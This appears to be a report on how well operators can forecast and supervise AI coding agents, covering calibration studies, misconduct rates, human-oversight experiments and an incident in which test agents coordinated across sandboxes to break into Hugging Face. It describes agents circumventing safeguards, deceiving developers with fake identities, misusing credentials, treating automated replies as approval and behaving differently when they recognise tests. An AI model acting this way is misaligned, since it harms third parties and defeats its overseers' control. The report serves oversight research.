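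*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Recent models are therefore better at stating how often they succeed, but not reliably better at recognising which attempts failed. Both properties were also modestly worse on GAIA's harder tasks, where an operator would have most use for them.

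The agent reported its confidence after it had finished the task. An operator could use that number to decide which results to check, but it is weaker evidence about whether an agent can judge a task before starting. Neither benchmark tests work on a software project, so the results may not carry over to coding agents.

Faulty grading can also make an agent look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer is graded as confident and wrong. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, and calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues excluded those tasks. The same could happen on coding benchmarks with faulty tests.

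Success can also depend on wording. Many of the models did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, although most coped with failing tools and reformatted data. Past successes may therefore be a less reliable basis for a forecast when the new request comes from someone who writes differently.

### How it will work

Working style is easier to forecast, at least on average. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analysed 143,209 runs by 125 configurations, each a combination of model, harness and settings. A script sorted each tool call into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing. Its main labels matched those of a panel of six language models for 82.4% of a test sample, so they are usable but imperfect.

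Eight numbers summarise each configuration. Four describe how much it explores, reads files, edits code outside the tests and runs tests. The other four describe how varied its actions are, how often it switches between kinds of action, whether it inspects its changes after the last edit, and whether it stops without a passing test. The numbers leave out success, the total number of actions and the names of the tools.

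To test whether these profiles carry over to unfamiliar projects, the researchers split 413 Python repositories in half. They computed each configuration's profile on one half and used cosine similarity to find the closest profile on the other. Among 111 configurations, the closest profile belonged to the same configuration 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random guessing. The rate was nearly the same (85.5%) among only the configurations that used the same generic harness. In a separate test with 16 configurations and a somewhat different profile, matching across programming languages was correct 90.3% of the time.

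Some of the success with new repositories may come from the tasks, since different configurations had attempted different mixes of tasks, and a similar mix in both halves would make the profiles easier to match. Identifying an agent among several is also a different problem from forecasting its behaviour, and the researchers did not measure forecast error. Still, an operator who knows that an agent often stops without a passing test has good reason to expect it to do the same in a new project.

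Agents with similar success rates often work in different ways. The researchers compared 60 pairs of configurations with the same harness and success rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 of the pairs, the agents differed clearly on at least three of six measures, such as the number of actions or test runs. When the researchers compared different runs of the same configuration, differences that broad appeared less than 1% of the time.

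*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) profiles agents using their written thoughts as well as their actions. In samples of 100 runs on software issues, carrying out actions made up 29.5% of the labelled behaviour for SWE-Agent and 17.3% for HyperAgent. The two samples contained different issues, so the agents' designs may not explain the whole gap.

### Steady on average, uneven from task to task

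*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (August 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea of a stable style. Banerjee and Raichura examined 9,191 coding runs by six agents and trained a simple model to predict success from 12 features of a run, such as its length, error rate and share of steps spent editing. They then used SHAP to calculate how much each feature contributed to each run's prediction. Their consistency score is the average similarity of these lists of contributions, and a score of 1 means that the same features mattered in the same proportions every time.

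| Agent | Consistency across all its runs | Consistency between runs of one task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 0.086 | 0.319 |

Each of the three Llama agents behaved somewhat consistently when it repeated a task but very differently from one task to the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about equally consistent within and across tasks. The sixth agent, GPT-4o, had too few repeated tasks for a comparison. If an agent resembles the Llama agents, watching it repeat one task ten times would be a poor guide to how it will behave on the next task.

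The size of the gap between the Claude and Llama agents deserves little weight, because the gap disappeared when the researchers compared the features directly instead of their contributions to the prediction. The Llama agents also shared a harness, which could explain part of the gap, and all the models are old. The features didn't predict success very well (AUROC 0.690), even though they came from finished runs.

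The two studies can both be right, because a profile averages over many tasks, and an average can be stable even when the tasks vary widely. A profile from 200 repositories may therefore predict an agent's average behaviour on the next 200 well without reliably predicting how it will handle the discount bug.

### How harness and tools shift behaviour

The profile belongs to the whole configuration, and an operator can change it without changing the model. Badertdinov and Golubev compared settings and model versions on 110 shared tasks:

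| Change | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, generic harness to Claude Code | Edits made with the harness's own editing tool | 37.0% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low to extra-high reasoning effort | Runs that inspected the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.5, medium to extra-high reasoning effort | Actions per run | 24.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Actions per run | 24.4 | 12.8 |

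The first row matters for monitoring because, under the generic harness, the model often edited files through shell commands and scripts. An operator who watched only the editing tool would have missed most of the changes. At higher effort, the model took more actions, mainly to explore and read the project. It did not take more actions after the last useful edit or passing test.

Changing an agent's tools can alter its behaviour even if it gains no new abilities. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as they tried to fix 65 bugs with six sets of tools, ten times for each combination, for a total of 11,700 runs. The sets offered roughly the same abilities in different forms. The basic set had only a shell, and another added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing.

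Average success rates were similar across the six versions, but consistency varied. Adding the simple tools raised pass^9 from 0.020 to 0.094 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, but only from 0.266 to 0.280 for Kimi K2.5 and from 0.252 to 0.283 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers think the simple tools helped by preventing slips such as malformed commands and broken edits, which were more common in the weakest model.

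With a search tool that accepted ordinary language, agents read a wider range of files across repeated runs, but their final fixes varied about as much as before. When agents wrote Python code instead of calling separate tools, they reached similar success rates with up to 41.6% fewer steps. A notepad for recording thoughts had little effect. An operator who switches to a new set of tools may therefore need new forecasts of cost, consistency and working style, even if the average success rate stays the same.

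### How often it will do something unwanted

Tests for unwanted acts measure how often they occur. A forecast that assigns this rate to every run can be perfectly calibrated, like the agent that says 70% every time, but it doesn't show which run to stop. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs. An operator who knew the rate of about 8% in advance could have planned for roughly ten bad runs, but would have had to watch all 122 to catch them.

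A test with no bad runs still leaves room for a substantial rate. Suppose an agent completes 300 test tasks without once disabling a failing check. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An agent that disables no checks in 300 test runs could still have a rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100 disabled checks over the next 10,000 tasks. The upper bound on the rate is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs, so an operator who wants to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean runs. The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the future ones. Thirty runs on each of ten tasks would support a much weaker conclusion than 300 runs on different tasks.

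Null results from real tests need the same caution. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. This is evidence against frequent sabotage in the situations they tested, but it can't rule out sabotage too rare to appear in the number of runs they did.

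OpenAI's simulations for GPT-6 Astra show how large a test may have to be. OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated tasks of the kind its own staff give to Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 740. In a test of 300 tasks, Astra would have had an 83% chance of no such flags and Sol a 67% chance. An operator would need about 30,000 tasks per model to reliably detect a difference this small, according to the sample-size formula for counterfactual tests.

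The flagged acts were ones an operator would want to prevent. In one, Astra took a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall, but it was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

### One act, several rates

AISI got much higher rates by putting models in a situation that invited misconduct. Its September 2026 evaluation gave agents a cybersecurity task inside a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others install. Astra also created false identities to deceive the software's developers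 and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

The test conditions limit what these figures can predict. AISI tested a pre-release version and switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. In some of those cases, it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

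Astra did worse than Sol in this simulation and better in OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks. Both results can be correct, because they describe different situations. The rate in ordinary use depends on how often a run gets into the dangerous situation as well as on what the agent does there:

P(attack) = P(situation) × P(attack | situation)

If 1 run in 2,000 reached a situation like AISI's, and the agent attacked in 29.2% of those runs, there would be an attack in about 1 run in 6,800 overall. The 1 in 2,000 is invented, and an operator would usually have no good estimate of the real figure. The operator's safeguards would also change the 29.2%. But a high attack rate in a deliberately tempting test can still be useful, because it lets researchers study an act that would hardly ever appear in a random sample of work.

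Measured misconduct rates also depend on how misconduct is defined. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives another AISI figure for Sol, which attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. That is nearly 100 times the rate of serious flags in the Codex simulation, but the tasks and definitions both differ, so neither number is the model's overall misconduct rate.

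### Estimating rates before release

Developers have begun to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in use. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, takes recent conversations with an older model and replaces the older model's reply with one from the new model. Researchers count the unwanted replies, then measure the same behaviour in real traffic after release to check the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the outcomes. According to a post on the study, when the rate of a kind of behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

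That comparison includes only the behaviours that changed substantially, and nobody knows before release which ones will. GMagazine reports more mixed results across all behaviours, especially against the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. An operator can make that forecast from their own logs, and it will often be hard to beat. It fails when an update changes the agent's behaviour, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

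The method can also reveal unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and automated review of replayed conversations would have caught this before release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour in the period studied, so it is weak evidence of how many unexpected behaviours such a review would catch.

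Coding agents are harder to replay because the new model may call a tool that the old one didn't, and the old transcript has no result for that call. Another model then has to invent a plausible result. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that, after improvements to this simulator, the score on a test of telling simulated runs from real ones rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI still describes producing realistic tool results as a central challenge.

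A replay can also miss rare acts because it covers only a sample of tasks. If an act occurs in 1 of 100,000 tasks, 54,000 replays have a 58% chance of missing it. Tests designed to tempt the agent help with acts that researchers already suspect. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for designing its test, but it considers spotting new kinds of failure an open problem.

### What it will do at one step

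The evidence on predicting a single step is thin and mostly indirect. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action when they repeated a task but varied the order. An invented pair of runs shows how much this matters:

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file | Run the tests |
| 2 | Run the tests | Read a file |
| 3 | Read a file | Edit the code |
| 4 | Edit the code | Read a file |

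Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so an operator who used Run 1 to forecast Run 2 would get the total for each action exactly right. But the actions come in a different order, so the operator would get all four steps wrong.

A behavioural profile has the same weakness. In the runs that Badertdinov and Golubev studied, reading files made up 27.8% of Claude Opus 5's classified actions under the generic harness, so guessing "it will read a file" at randomly chosen steps would be right only about 28% of the time. Small habits can be far more predictable. When Opus 5 ran tests with pytest, a common testing tool, it asked for brief output 99.8% of the time, but predicting this habit doesn't help anyone decide whether to let the agent continue.

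An operator who has paused the agent before a step can make a better forecast by sampling the decision repeatedly from the same context, without executing any of the samples. If the model proposes to edit the test file in 6 of 20 samples, the operator can estimate about a 30% chance that it will do so when resumed. This method uses everything in the context, including the latest error message, which a profile doesn't include. But it takes 20 model calls for one step, and the next draw remains uncertain. For an irreversible command, having the harness ask for approval would usually be simpler.

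### Why forecasts fail to carry over

A model update can overturn a forecast. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a fault in the network gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, which may partly explain why the forecast was wrong.

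Trends in working style can reverse as well. The average number of actions per run fell from 47.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 42.8 for Opus 4.7 and 33.2 for Opus 4.8, all under the same harness and effort setting. The average then rose to 47.6 for Opus 5, whereas an operator who extended the earlier trend would have expected it to fall further.

New tools allow actions that could not occur in earlier tests. An agent without email access cannot email a customer the wrong message, so a clean test record, however long, is no evidence of what it would do with an email account. The effects that Xu, Saghir and colleagues measured came from tools with roughly equal abilities, and tools that add abilities could well change behaviour more.

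Longer runs give an agent more chances to succeed and to fail. If each step independently had a 0.1% chance of an unwanted act, the chance of at least one would be about 5% in a run of 50 steps (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and about 39% in a run of 500. The risk per step may change as the context fills up or the agent gets stuck, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

Short tests can underestimate an agent's abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. If AISI had stopped every run after 15 hours, it would have recorded about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes as failures. AISI has found more generally that raising the compute limit changes the capability it measures and how difficult a task agents can solve.

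Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which AISI names as the main limitation of its supply-chain results. A model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or attack more readily because it believes the targets aren't real. A benchmark of old software bugs has a similar problem, and Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge that their profiles may partly reflect habits that agents show only on benchmarks.

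*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites a test designed to tempt models into misconduct, in which the rate fell from 55.4% for Sol to 0% for Astra. In realistic work settings, Astra's rate was still a third to a half of Sol's, and less serious flags were almost exactly as common as before. This difference might arise because Astra recognised the test or because its training was narrow. The post argues that OpenAI had trained away particular failures without fixing their underlying cause. That is plausible, but a model that had really improved in general could also do best on the most obvious temptations. Under either explanation, an operator who had forecast Astra's behaviour at work from the 0% would have been much too optimistic.

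Replayed conversations make models less likely to suspect a test because they begin with real requests. In OpenAI's study, models showed signs of suspicion about as often in the replays as in real traffic, and much more often in traditional evaluations. An operator can do something similar by giving a new model version a sample of last month's tasks, in copies of the projects as they were then, before letting it work on current ones. The comparison would cover the operator's own harness, tools and instructions, but a few hundred tasks would reveal only fairly common changes in behavior.

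## Studies of people supervising coding agents

A log, a chain of thought or a forecast helps only if the operator reads it and draws the right conclusion. Researchers have begun to study this with interviews, surveys, laboratory tasks and records of product use. Better information could help people understand what an agent did, catch its errors or predict what it will do next. It could also make them more confident without improving any of these abilities, so a good study measures confidence separately.

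### What operators read

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The developers spent their effort on instructions and plans beforehand and on checking the result afterwards, and rarely watched an agent while it worked.

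Many developers took shortcuts when checking the agent's results. Some read the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, although Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents dropped over a quarter of their planned steps. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though the tests would not catch a disabled discount check. Developers also spot-checked files and skimmed the agent's summaries, and some trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit". Another developer instead read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked.

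Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. The developers they interviewed usually gave agents small tasks, which makes a quick check more reasonable than after a run of several hours.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did, so few say they use the tool-call log, which is the best record of an agent's actions. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

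About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, but 61% of them still often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. Among the other respondents, 67% did so. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial one. However, developers who inspected the code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review.

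Wu and colleagues found that respondents who knew about security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest). The association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who follow the subject may be more candid about their habits, so knowing about problems may not make anyone careless. The respondents were volunteers, and nobody checked their descriptions of their own behaviour against their sessions.

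*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users. Twelve named gradually losing their understanding of the codebase as a leading concern, but 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones.

### Attention and understanding during a task

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) is a study of four software engineers at a company in the Philippines who each completed one task with the coding agent Cline. The agent had to write a script that found an Excel file with a "dashboard" sheet and copied its data. The engineers paid most attention during planning. While Cline worked, two of them looked around the room, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title.

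Afterwards, without the code in front of them, none of the four participants could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. A competent reviewer might reasonably forget the number of functions. The study also had no comparison group writing the script by hand, so it can't show how much of the forgetting came from using an agent. It usefully describes how attention can fade, but a sample of four is too small to establish how often this happens.

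*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) studied longer and more realistic work. Ten experienced developers had up to two and a quarter hours to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 67,000 lines, using GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers recorded the developers' prompts and screens and counted how many of 136 automated tests their code passed. After each task, the developers explained their process and how their solution worked. Three language models graded the explanations of the first two tasks, for a maximum of 14 points.

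For eight of the ten, results and understanding went together, in that both were in the upper half of the group or both in the lower half. The other two show that they can come apart:

| Developer | Tests passed | Understanding score | Share of session spent watching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P06 | 112 of 136 | 0 of 14 | 11.7% |
| P08 | 31 of 136 | 10 of 14 | 38.0% |

One developer, P06, repeatedly asked the agent to check its own work but told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Anyone who judged P06's supervision by the finished program would have thought it excellent.

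The four developers who did well on both measures spent only 1.5% of their time viewing code. They tried out the running application, ran tests and watched the agent for about a quarter of the session. This suggests people can learn a fair amount about a change without reading it line by line. But developers who already understood the application better may have found the agent's work easier to follow, so the result doesn't show that watching produced their understanding. The questions concerned the developer's process and the finished code, so a high score doesn't mean someone knew why the agent chose one edit over another.

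### A clearer interface and the same missed errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on catching errors. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, mainly browses websites, but its users face much the same problem as the operator of a coding agent. They receive an answer and a long record of steps, and must decide whether the answer is right.

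In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the standard interface, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They found the list repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed the child's price because it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the correct answer.

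The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Participants used each design on different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the errors were to spot. But their reasons also point to a problem with the flowchart. They often accepted a wrong answer because the overall process looked reasonable, even though a reasonable process can include a mistaken step.

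For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the standard interface and four with the new one, half of them wrong in each case. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers reported effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

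g = J × (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / s

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the averages with the new and standard interfaces, s is the standard deviation, and J is the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Standard | New | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
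| Confidence overall | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when they accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

Accuracy rose by only two judgements, from 35 correct out of 48 to 37. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the entire gain came from two correct answers that they had wrongly rejected with the standard interface.

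The change in participants' confidence was more worrying. With the standard interface, they were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so they could have used their doubts to decide what to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because participants missed only 11 errors in each condition and the interval for the change in confidence barely excludes zero.

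The green check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed it as met. A coding agent's false report of passing tests would also get a green check mark. An interface that checked each requirement independently might work better, but this study didn't test one.

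Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Few operators would do that for routine work. Half the answers in the study were wrong. If mistakes are rarer in ordinary use, people may check less carefully and miss a larger share of them.

Supervisors also have to correct the problems they find. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight methods for computer-use agents, in which the method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

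### Explanations of runs that have failed

Explanations appear to help more when people already know that something went wrong. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) built a system that turns the record of a failed run into a report. GPT-4 first classifies the failure, for example as a misunderstanding of the task. The system then produces a diagram of the run, a written explanation of the cause and recommended fixes.

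Joshi tested the reports with ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs. Each participant saw three failures, one as a raw transcript, one with an explanation from a general-purpose chatbot and one with the structured report. These are the averages for the developers:

| Measure | Raw transcript | With chatbot explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to understand the failure | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
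| Accuracy in identifying the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Quality of the proposed fix (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

Non-technical participants improved even more, from 18% accuracy with the raw transcript to 76% with the structured report. Accuracy and confidence rose together, unlike in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. Operators can already paste a transcript into a chatbot, so the chatbot explanation is the most relevant comparison for them. It produced more than half of the developers' gain in accuracy.

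These numbers warrant caution for several reasons. In the abstract, Joshi claims 73% higher accuracy in proposing fixes, but in the table the developers' average rating for fixes rose by 65% and the non-technical group's more than doubled. Joshi describes two expert reviewers for the proposed fixes but no procedure for scoring the causes. Each person saw only one failure per condition, so right-or-wrong scores averaging 89% would have a standard deviation of about 30 points. The reported standard deviation is 8 points, which implies some form of partial credit that Joshi doesn't explain.

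The fix ratings may also measure how well participants could copy, because the structured report already contained recommended fixes. The reviewers noted that these had directly improved participants' proposals. Such recommendations could still help an operator if they are right. In a separate check, the system put 6 of 32 failures in the wrong category, and the study did not measure how wrong explanations affect people.

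The failures were simple too. They came from a GPT-4 agent attempting short programming exercises. In 18 of the 32 failures, the agent reached its iteration limit without making progress, and Joshi had set that limit as low as one in some runs. It is much easier to work out that an agent needed more attempts than to explain why it disabled a test it could have passed.

Other explanation tools remain proposals. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Autocomplete*, designed CopilotLens, which summarises each file an agent changed and, on request, suggests which parts of the codebase influenced the change. It infers these influences from the finished output, so they are guesses. Ye and colleagues left testing with users to later work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for automated monitors that look for important choices an agent made without telling the user.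 It scores only the monitors, so people might still ignore or misread a good monitor's findings.

### Approvals and interruptions in deployed products

Laboratory studies are small, but vendors can measure what millions of users do. The figures here all come from Anthropic, which sells the product they describe. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the product's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic used the 97% figure to argue for auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, screens the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes inattention to "approval fatigue", which sets in after people have clicked "approve" many times.

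An approval rate by itself can't show whether anyone is paying attention. Imagine two operators who each receive 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful. One reads every request, while the other rejects 30 at random:

| | Reads every request | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 30 of 30 | About 1 of 30 |
| Safe requests rejected | 0 of 970 | About 29 of 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

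Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful operator should approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the commands are safe and routine. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since the agent may have made better requests or the harness may have required approval for different actions.

Measuring attention requires knowing which requests were dangerous. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic ran a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. A fair comparison with the classifier would also need the number of safe commands each side blocked, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic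 had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was making the classifier the default for most individual and team plans.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual actions by reflex. That would fit the attention to planning that Catalan and colleagues observed. But a user may reject a plan just to ask for a small revision, while a request to run a test offers little to revise. So rejection rates could differ even if people read plans and actions with equal care.

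Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, looked at how users' habits change with experience. According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something seems unusual.

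The rise in interruptions may show that experienced users supervise more selectively, but it may also result from more of them turning off approval requests. Without those requests, users can't stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who gave up after ten. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, and Anthropic noted that some of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect users setting up the product to suit themselves (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, reposted by The Greek Courier).

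None of these counts measures the operator's understanding. An operator who approves the edit to the discount test may know what it does and want it, may trust the agent's stated reason, or may not have read the request, and the product records the same click in each case. An interruption is slightly more informative because the user has usually objected to something, but the objection may be wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

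### Predicting what the agent will do

None of these studies asked people to predict an agent's next action or what it would do if the input changed. Counterfactual simulatability tests an explanation by asking for the second kind of prediction. Joshi came closest by asking what would fix each failure. A proposed fix is a prediction that the agent would succeed under different conditions, but the reviewers rated the proposals without running the agent again. Karvonen and colleagues tested predictions about altered inputs, but used language models rather than people as the readers.

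Existing studies are also too small to detect modest improvements. According to the sample-size formula for counterfactual tests, a study would need about 290 judgements per interface to show that an interface raises correct judgements from 70% to 80%, six times as many as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had. The number actually needed could be higher or lower, because judgements by the same person are not independent.

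To test directly whether explanations help people predict a coding agent's decisions, researchers could pause the agent just before it edits a file and ask people to estimate the chance that the edit disables the discount check. One group would read only the transcript, and another would also read an explanation. The researchers would then sample the agent's decision repeatedly to see which group's estimates were closer. They would also need a third group that knew only how often the agent had disabled checks in similar projects, because that number alone might help people predict the decision as well as the explanation does.

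## What incident investigations have been able to establish

When an agent causes serious damage, people read its records far more closely than most developers do in daily work, and some of them get access that ordinary operators never have. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' full chains of thought, the best access any investigation has had so far.

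### The break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents run in the same kind of loop as agents that fix ordinary bugs. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks to measure the models' full abilities.

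OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but the agents all fetched software packages from the same internal server. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on this server, and other agents replied. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board by July 13, and more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed.

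OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped early on July 12 for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

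OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20. Credentials in files the agents had left behind matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. This evidence let the two companies identify the attacker without relying on anything an agent said.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On June 27, a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agent activity crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7.

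### How the outside researchers worked

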